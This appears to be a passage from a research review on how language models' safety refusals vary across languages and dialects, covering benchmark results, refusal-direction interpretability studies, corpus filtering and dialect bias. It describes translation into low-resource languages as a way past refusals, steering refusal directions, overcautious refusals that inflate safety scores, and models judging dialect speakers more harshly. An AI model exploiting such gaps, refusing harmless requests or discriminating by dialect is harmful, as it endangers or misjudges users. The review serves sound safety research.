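Grok may look safer outside English only because it failed to understand some requests, as happened with Telugu in the joint government exercise. To check, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to sort Grok's answers in four languages into genuine answers and those showing that Grok had not understood the language.

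| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe-response rate | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction hardly changes the gap, so outright incomprehension doesn't explain it. Partial understanding is harder to rule out, because the team instructed GPT-4.1 mini to count any refusal of a harmful request as genuine. That would include refusals where the tested model recognised one alarming word and missed the rest. The team also compared 300 pairs of answers by hand, from configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource language, so vaguer answers alone don't explain the difference.

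Some of those refusals may have been unnecessary. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or close to it, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details. A model gets full marks on this test for refusing such a question, so an overcautious model would look safe. Without a matching set of harmless requests, nobody can tell how much of Grok's better record in Bengali is due to overcaution.

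Zhang and colleagues have no explanation of the mechanism, but they suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety. A model with strong English safety training may lose some of it in other languages, while one with weak training has little to lose. Grok fits this pattern, as do most of the Claude and GPT results on MultiJail. DeepSeek doesn't, because its rates are low and English is still its worst language, though the margin may reflect very few prompts.

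English-speaking writers also wrote the MultiJail prompts, and translation may have made some of them less pointed. The team argues that this isn't the main cause, because every model received the same translations but only some did worst in English. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because if translation blunts a request, the models most likely to answer the original have the most room to improve.

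### Less predictable answers in low-resource languages

Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, so the results also show how often a model changed its behaviour on the same request. Prompts that got a safe answer on some attempts and an unsafe one on others were more common in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, and least common in English.

Whether the same prompts fail every time matters when an attacker can retry them. In an invented example, two languages have 100 prompts each and an unsafe-response rate of 10%. In the first language, the same ten prompts always fail, while in the second, every prompt fails one time in ten. After ten attempts at each prompt, an attacker would have harmful answers to ten prompts in the first language and about 65 in the second. An average rate from a single run would miss most of this difference, and a single run would also give a noisier estimate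 of how the model treats any given prompt.

### Translation and the largest prompt-specific gaps

In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali.

Bad translation is an obvious possible cause. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66 (11% in total). That is a high share, given that MultiJail's translators were supposed to be native speakers. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about medicine.

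Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimate that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. Quality scores from four automated tools had an average correlation of about −0.10 with the gaps, and squaring that gives 1%. The native speakers' ratings correlated even more weakly, at −0.01.

This probably understates the effect of bad translations, for two reasons. First, the automated tools measure translation quality poorly. Their scores had an average correlation with the native speakers' ratings of only 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese, and a noisy measure makes any relationship look weaker. Second, the team used rank correlations, which reflect the order of the gaps but not their size, and mistranslations seem to matter most among the largest gaps. Of the 50 largest gaps in the three rated languages, six involved severe mistranslations,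 compared with two expected by chance. Translation therefore explains a good deal about some extreme prompts, even though it explains little about a typical one.

The hot-wiring prompt shows how much one bad item can distort the results. It accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps, each in a different language, ranging from 5.0 to 8.6. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster more in concrete, physical harms such as theft and weapons than in abstract ones such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average, 4.0, but at least eight of its eighteen entries come from the hot-wiring prompt. Without them, the average falls to about 2.1, just below that of discrimination (2.2). The average for weapons, 2.7 over sixteen entries, doesn't depend on this prompt. Overall, language and type of harm together explain just 8.2% of the variation in the gaps.

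Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. The native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translations and very large gaps, and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. One asked for a named person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries, so a model may be less likely to treat the request as a privacy violation in Bengali. The annotators did not check prompts with small gaps, where mismatches may be just as common. Zhang and colleagues call cultural mismatch a plausible but unconfirmed factor.

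The prompt-specific gaps do help to predict results. The team hid a random fifth of the data and measured how often the formula ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one. It did so 94% of the time with the gaps included and 89% without them. When the team hid a whole language, the formula scored 87.5%, compared with 70% for the best simple alternative they tried, which was each model's average rate. However, they did not try the obvious alternative of using each prompt's average rate in the other nine languages, which might have come closer to the formula's score.

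### What Anthropic publishes about refusals in several languages

Developers can test a model before its release, while outside researchers usually test it afterwards. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The harmful requests cover 16 policy areas, and the card gives the harmless-response rate, the share of these requests where the answer did not help with the harm. It also includes tests with harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

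| | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: harmless-response rate | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests: share refused | 0% | 0.34% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's text. The one on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, includes safety instructions, and with it the share of harmful answers fell from 5.3% to 0.5%. Businesses that build products on the model write their own system prompts, so their users may not get the same protection.

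Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, much as the models in the joint exercise warned users and then helped them. Anthropic deliberately graded these answers strictly, and many of those it marked down actively discouraged drug use. It also ran the tests without the extra filters it uses in its products. These rates are therefore not comparable with the Stanford team's.

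The tables pool all seven languages, which hides any gap between them. If the languages had equal weight, an overall unsafe-response rate of 5.3% could mean 4% in six languages and 13% in the seventh, and that seventh language could be English. We also can't tell from a pooled rate whether the system prompt on claude.ai works as well in Hindi as in English.

None of the seven languages is low-resource by MultiJail's definition. The list leaves out Bengali, Swahili, Javanese, Telugu, Amharic, Gujarati and Yoruba. Anthropic tests some low-resource languages for other purposes. Its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced a comparison of the model's accuracy in English and in several low-resource languages.

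## What happens inside a model when a harmful request comes in another language

The tests described so far grade a model's answers. If a model complies with a harmful request in Yoruba, these tests can't show whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway. Since 2025, several teams have examined the internal states of open-weight models to find out which happens, and their conclusions conflict.

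### Internal states and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At every layer, it represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. Requests with similar meanings tend to be close together in this space.

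The refusal direction is a difference of means. Researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, take the vector at the end of each request, average each set and subtract:

refusal direction = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests)

In an invented example with two dimensions, harmful English requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2), so the refusal direction, which is the difference between them, is (4, 0). The second number, which might reflect the language of the text, cancels out because it is the same for both sets. If another language had averages of (3, 7) and (1, 7), its refusal direction would be (2, 0), which points the same way but is half as long.

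Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, as in this example, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024, working in English, that this single direction tracks whether a model refuses. Strengthening or weakening it makes the model refuse more or less often, so it helps cause refusals.

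### English-like states in the middle layers

Refusals learned in English could carry over to other languages if the model converts requests into something like English along the way. The best-known evidence for such a conversion comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024), which studied Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English text. The paper applied the model's final output step to the states in its middle layers to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Even when neither the question nor the answer was in English, the middle layers often favoured the English word for the answer.

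Later work mostly supports this. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites two more studies, both from 2025, that found that English serves as an internal default. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that when models translate single words, their middle layers often hold the right answer in a language other than the one requested. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in R1-Qwen-32B, a larger reasoning model, the internal states for high-resource languages were consistently closer to those for English than the states for other languages were.

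Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that how English the states look depends on the model and the method. They repeated the translation test using only languages other than English. Llama 2 still gave English words a relatively high probability, but the effect was weaker in Aya-23, a more multilingual model, and weaker still in the Swiss model Apertus.

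They then compared Wendler's method with one that classifies each state by the language whose typical region of the space it lies in. The second method found much less English. In Llama 3.1, for example, Wendler's method still showed a strong English signal at layers where the second already pointed mainly to the language of the prompt. There is no independent way to check which method is right.

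Bayazit and colleagues had also expected post-training to make the states more English, since instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. But post-training made little difference, and the states changed much more during pretraining. This suggests the lean toward English comes mainly from the pretraining mixture, at least in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They did not test very low-resource languages, where safeguards are weakest.

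### Nearly parallel directions in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the XSafety team) compared refusal directions across languages. They built PolyRefuse by translating harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They first measured how often three models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. A judge model graded the answers after they were translated back into English.

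| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
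| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

All three models do far worse in Yoruba than in any other language. Korean and Japanese are the next worst in all three. The amount of text can't explain this, because Japanese is in the highest of Joshi and colleagues' resource classes. Some of these answers may be indirect refusals that the judge missed, as happened with Japanese in the joint government exercise.

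The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that models use the same refusal mechanism for English and other languages. They argue that jailbreaks still work in some languages because the models' representations of harmful and harmless requests lie too close together in those languages, which leaves the refusal signal weak. Consistent with this, harmful requests that the models answered tended to lie between the harmless requests and the harmful ones they refused.

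The team measured the separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each group is compact and far from the other. English scored highest in every model, but the score doesn't explain the Yoruba result in two of the three models. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen had the same reversal. Gemma was the only model in which Yoruba was the worst separated of the five languages scored. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though they lie close to the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is a poor test of their explanation.

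The method also biases the result toward parallel directions. Before calculating each direction, the team dropped the harmful requests that the model was more likely to answer than to refuse. This removes few requests in German but probably most of them in Yoruba. The remaining Yoruba requests would be those that the model handled most like English ones, so the Yoruba direction would look closer to the English direction than it is for a typical request.

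### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova added three languages and repeated the analysis on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table lists resource classes from Joshi and colleagues, and separation is again the silhouette score.

| Language | Resource class | Larger relative | Harmful compliance | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | – | 4.9% | 0.356 |
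| Belarusian | 3 | Russian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | none | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | Turkish (distant) | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | Persian | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here separation follows compliance almost perfectly, with only Bashkir and Tajik out of order. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation better than their own scores do. The score also depends heavily on the model. Yoruba scores 0.085 here but 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, where it ranks above German.

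The directions were less universal. Belarusian's was close to English's, but those for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik differed widely from it. The cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01 at layer 30, where the English direction worked best, but the two lined up at layers 35 to 40. Tajik's lined up best with English's at layers 20 to 25. Comparing directions at only one layer can therefore miss a signal present at another.

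Ivanova concludes that directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably influence refusals in any language. That is somewhat too strong, since in her own figures the Tajik direction has a large effect in Belarusian. Translation errors may also have raised the compliance rates. She checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

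### How much of the English signal remains in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reject the idea of a universal refusal direction for the languages they studied: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English refusal direction reappears when harmful requests come in another language:

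retained signal = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction) × 100%

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. In the invented example above, the English direction was (4, 0) and the other was (2, 0). The top of the fraction is 4 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 8 and the bottom is 4 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 16, so the second language retains 50%. For Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, the real top is 4.73 and the real bottom is 17.32, so Swahili retains 27%.

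A low percentage can mean that the other language's direction is shorter than the English one, that it points a different way, or both. For Swahili in Llama, both are true: the cosine similarity is 0.46, which implies that the Swahili direction is about 59% as long as the English one (0.46 × 0.59 = 0.27).

That 27% is by far the best result in the study. Each cell in the table gives the figure for literal translations first, then the figure for localized prompts.

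| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |

A negative value means harmful requests shift the model's state slightly away from refusal, as measured by the English direction. Except in the one Swahili case, all the cosine similarities are between −0.15 and 0.15, close to what random directions would give.

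The localized prompts come from LoDNA, a dataset the team built from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety test. Native speakers corrected machine translations to make the literal version, then rewrote each prompt to suit local usage. Localized prompts retained less of the signal than literal ones in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about 3 percentage points. The difference should be larger if models failed only because a foreign idiom or setting confused them, so the language itself seems to matter much more than the wording.

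But many of the rewrites may have changed too little to test this properly. In one Swahili example about a fake bank account, the localized version only replaces *bandia* with a synonym, *feki*. The literal and localized directions also share harmless prompts, which pushes their similarity, which ranged from 0.95 to 0.996, towards 1.

The choice of harmless prompts is a bigger weakness. They came from one dataset in English, a collection of parallel sentences in Twi, and other instruction datasets in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. Subtracting the harmless average should leave a direction that represents only what makes a request harmful. If the harmless texts also differ in topic and style between languages, the direction will include those differences, and its similarity to the English direction will fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

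Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the probability of a model beginning its answer with a standard refusal phrase averaged about 1%. This is not a refusal rate, because models can refuse in other words or in another language. Qwen answered one Twi request in French, apologising and guessing that the user had written in Wolof.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how models represent harmful requests. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models usually recognise the harm but fail to act on it. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

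The team calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far along it the request lay. If you pick one harmful and one harmless request at random, the harmful one should have the higher score. It did so more than 85% of the time in most languages, including many where the model usually complied. (Chance would be 50%.)

A model can rank harmful requests above harmless ones and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6, and in English harmful requests score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. If harmful requests in Amharic score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the model still ranks them correctly but refuses none of them. Aziz and colleagues found this kind of shift, in which harmful requests score lower in low-resource languages.

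Their remedy, based on this finding, uses a small detector to decide when to strengthen the refusal signal. The detector is adjusted with 64 examples in each language. Refusals of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Among the harmful requests that still got through, the detector had missed 94% in Gemma but caught 68% in Qwen, which answered them anyway. So even models of similar size seem to fail for different reasons. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also finds internal pathways that languages share, and targets them in safety training.

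Refusals can also be poor evidence that a model recognises harm. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a request was harmful. In Amharic it refused slightly more harmless requests (5.4%) than harmful ones (4.4%).

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) made a more demanding comparison by pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one that had a similar length and structure and differed in only a few words. They translated both into 17 languages besides English and sorted the 18 languages into four tiers by available training data. With plain translations, Llama's compliance averaged about 8% in the top tier and over 70% in the lower two, with 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

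In the top three tiers, a simple classifier could usually distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal states, even in languages where the model mostly complied. This matches Aziz and colleagues' account. But in Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier's accuracy fell towards chance in the later layers, so the models seem to no longer represent the harm there. Ifebi and colleagues also found that the directions that represent harmfulness were 85 to 90 degrees from the English ones in the lowest tier, and 40 to 65 degrees even in the top tier.

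They describe Swahili as an outlier because it did much worse than Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, which are in the same tier. But Swahili may be in the wrong tier. Aziz and colleagues, who sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, put it with Yoruba and Amharic.

### How far the studies conflict

The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Wang and colleagues call the difference of means a refusal direction and Aziz and colleagues call nearly the same quantity a harmfulness direction. In English, the model refuses most harmful requests, so this difference mixes recognising harm with refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) separated the two in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages, and found their directions almost at right angles in every layer. Such a model could easily recognise a harmful request without refusing it.

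The choice of harmless requests probably explains another part of the difference between the studies. PolyRefuse's harmless requests are everyday instructions, so a model might distinguish them from a request about weapons by topic alone. This could be why harmful requests in Yoruba look recognisable in Aziz and colleagues' results, while recognition falls towards chance in *Minionese*, which closely matches each harmful request with a harmless one. The two teams also looked at different layers, however. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that models represent harmfulness less well in lower-resource languages when the harmless requests are hard to tell from the harmful ones.

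The disagreement over whether the directions are parallel is harder to settle. Oppong and colleagues' cosine similarities were near zero, so their low percentages cannot be explained by directions that were parallel but short, which would have fit Wang and colleagues' findings. But the two studies have no low-resource language in common, and Wang and colleagues dropped requests that the model was likely to answer. Oppong and colleagues' main results come from a single layer, and their harmless prompts were mismatched. Running both analyses on the same Yoruba and Swahili prompts, across all layers and with matched harmless requests, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

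A model's internal geometry also predicts only roughly how often it refuses harmful requests. In Llama, Swahili retained 27% of the English signal and Amharic −7%. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic. In Qwen, both languages retained about −1%, but the model refused 22.9% of harmful requests in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic.

The behavioural figures are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma complied with 56.6% of harmful requests in Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues used the same test requests but a different judge model, and got 33.4%. When people checked a sample of that judge's verdicts, most of its errors were answers it had wrongly counted as refusals, so the true figure is probably higher than 33.4%.

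Almost all of this work uses open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading closed models, whose internal states outsiders can't inspect. The studies focus on models that are safest, or nearly safest, in English, so they don't explain the Grok configurations that Zhang and colleagues found to be least safe in English.

### Whether a related language helps

Belarusian has little web text but is closely related to Russian, which has a lot. In Ivanova's study, the compliance rate for harmful requests in Belarusian was 24.7%, far below the rates for the other low-resource languages, so the model may be applying what it learned from Russian. If that were generally true, a language's own share of the web would matter less than its relatives' share.

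Tajik is a strong counterexample. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, and Aziz and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian. Yet a larger version of Qwen complied with 92% in Tajik, the worst rate in Ivanova's study. One possible reason is that Tajik is written in Cyrillic and Persian in Arabic script, whereas Belarusian and Russian are both written in Cyrillic and so share many word pieces.

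The amount of data in a language explains the ranking at least as well as having a large relative does. Compliance in Ivanova's five languages rises steadily as the resource class falls, and Yoruba, with no large relative, does better than Tajik. Belarusian has both a large relative and more data of its own, so it can't show which explanation is right. Aziz and colleagues looked for family patterns by checking whether examples in one low-resource language improved harm detection in another. They found no consistent advantage for languages of the same family or script, although six languages are too few to settle the question.

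Tajik could provide a more direct test, because the same requests can be written in Cyrillic or Persian script. If the model refused far more of them in Persian script, refusal would depend heavily on shared spelling. If it still complied with nearly all of them, the shortage of Tajik text would be the more likely cause.

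## Whose usage and norms web text records

Web text can be scarce for part of a language as well as for a whole language such as Tajik. Some groups of English speakers have written far more of the web's English than others. Sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies with society, helps identify which people and situations a web corpus samples.

### What a model of "English" is a model of

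*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a variety as a population of texts set apart by who produced them, in what situation and when. A variety can be as broad as English or as narrow as one politician's speeches. Linguists can call Scots a variety without having to settle whether it is a language or a dialect of English. The table explains related terms.

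| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | the variety of a particular group | African American English |
| Register | the variety of a particular situation | patent prose, or a phone call between friends |
| Speech community | people who share norms for using and judging language, even if they speak differently | Nigerians who expect formal English at a job interview and Pidgin at the market |
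| Standard-language ideology | the belief that one variety is inherently more correct or clearer | calling Nigerian Pidgin "broken English" |
| Diglossia | a community's use of two varieties for different purposes | Standard Arabic in newspapers, Egyptian Arabic at home |
| Code-switching | moving between languages within a conversation or sentence | a Hindi chat message that ends in English |

Counts of web pages by language reveal little about whose usage and norms the pages record. A page that switches between Hindi and English, for example, counts as only one language.

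Grieve and colleagues argue that a language model always models particular varieties of a language. Every corpus represents some variety, even if nobody has worked out which, and a model that learns to predict the corpus models that variety. If a developer wants a model of American English but collects text mostly from educated, middle-class white people in big coastal cities, the result is a model of those people's English.

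They expect such a mismatch to cause two kinds of harm. The model will interpret some people's language less accurately, as when a model trained only on American English misinterprets the British word "boot". It will also repeat stereotypes about people missing from the corpus, because its training text contains only other people's descriptions of them.

The first part of this argument is true almost by definition. The claim that a more representative corpus would reduce stereotypes is empirical, and Grieve and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. Post-training also adds its own text, so a finished chatbot is not simply a model of the web. Grieve and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's dialogue is much less diverse and more artificial than everyday English conversation.

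### How filters choose among writers of English

OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on Common Crawl pages selected by a quality filter. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description. The filter, a classifier, learns to distinguish one group of texts (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts) from a random sample of Common Crawl. It then scores each new text by how likely the text is to belong to the first group.

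They ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched the schools to local statistics. Average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated places. Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values and quadrupling the size of the school each added about one percentage point. A school in a wholly urban county scored about seven points higher than one in a wholly rural county. Together, these factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

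The subject of an article mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter seems mainly to measure how closely a text resembles national news and reference writing. Part of the social skew probably comes from who learns to write that way.

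The scores did not match other ideas of quality. Reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied ten filters using 10.3 million self-descriptions by website creators. They found that some quality filters in effect select by topic, and that language identification can miss English from some parts of the world.

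Blocklists are a cruder kind of filter. C4, a corpus made from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, excludes every document containing a word on a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a program trained on 60 million tweets to guess each document's variety of English.

| Variety, according to the program | Share of documents the blocklist removed | Share of the filtered corpus |
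|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list was meant to catch obscene and hateful text, but only 31% of the removed documents fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that African American English made up 0.11% of C4 documents even without the blocklist, so the blocklist isn't the main reason C4 has so little of it. Its share was below 0.2% in all twelve corpora they examined.

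Even these figures are probably too high. Deas and colleagues used the same labelling program as Dodge and colleagues, but asked native speakers to check some of the labels. Among C4 documents that the program labelled as African American English with at least 90% confidence, only 23% had recognisable features of the dialect. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Of the texts that did have the features, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The 42% removal rate is also uncertain, because many of the removed documents may not have been in African American English.

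Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, so a filter built on Wikipedia doesn't always disadvantage the dialect. Most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than rap lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

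Developers can also extend English filters to other languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated sample pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with English filters. They trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. They report that selecting data this way did not lower scores on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. This is good evidence that the filters don't remove local facts, but weaker evidence that they preserve local norms, because a model can learn facts about Nigerian weddings from a foreign travel guide.

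### Judging people by their dialect

A model trained on little text by speakers of a dialect, and a good deal of text mocking them, may learn to associate those speakers with negative traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which researchers play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers.

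The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and added unpaired tweets in both varieties. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared how likely the model was to continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent". No prompt mentioned race. They tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

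The adjectives that the models linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that Americans had reported in surveys since 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they favoured conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models gave much more favourable adjectives.

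The important result is the difference between the dialects. The rates themselves mean little, since no court would convict someone based on a single tweet. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Newer models show similar patterns. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same paired tweets on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, standard English did better on almost every trait, usually by a small to moderate amount. When they saw both tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants, the gap grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Many of the largest gaps were in traits like articulation and incoherence, which partly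 describe the writing itself, so those ratings are weaker evidence of prejudice against a person than ratings of a trait like laziness would be.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added two Nigerian varieties: Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, which has prestige in schools and offices. They used 260 sentences, each in four varieties, and asked ten open-weight models to describe the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The table converts the average scores into percentages, showing how much more or less likely negative adjectives were than for standard American English.

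| Variety | Tenant | Neighbour | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | +3% | +24% | +22% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | +20% | +9% | +12% |
| Nigerian Standard English | −7% | −21% | −16% |

The evidence is stronger for African American English than for Pidgin. Positive adjectives became less likely for African American English, whereas both positive and negative adjectives became more likely for Pidgin, with positive ones rising by about 7% in the neighbour setting, nearly as much as negative ones. This may partly reflect the models' difficulty with Pidgin rather than bias against its speakers. However, "foreign" was more than twice as likely for a neighbour who wrote in Pidgin.

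All of these effects are small, only modestly larger than the differences the same method measured between people who like red and people who like blue. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

The problem also appears in German, where *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports mostly moderate to large effects. Dialect can affect refusals too. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two open models almost never refused a request when its instructions were in African American or Singaporean English.

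According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), models can identify features of African American English but overwhelmingly answer in mainstream English. This may not be harmful, since Deas and colleagues cite research by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. None of these studies measures hidden prejudice in the leading closed models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much remains in them.

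### Text in a language that its speakers did not write

African American English has many writers online, even if corpora contain little of their work, but much of the available text in a small language may not come from its speakers. A page labelled Yoruba could be a Bible chapter, a machine-translated hotel listing or a mislabelled English page.

For a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, 51 volunteers who together spoke about 70 languages checked five public web corpora. Some of the collections for small languages contained no usable text. Thompson and colleagues found in 2024 that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in low-resource languages.

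English corpora contain machine translations too. The largest source of text in C4 is Google's patent site, and Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. Software probably translated many of these. But English has so much original text that translations are a small share of the total, whereas in a small language they can make up most of the text.

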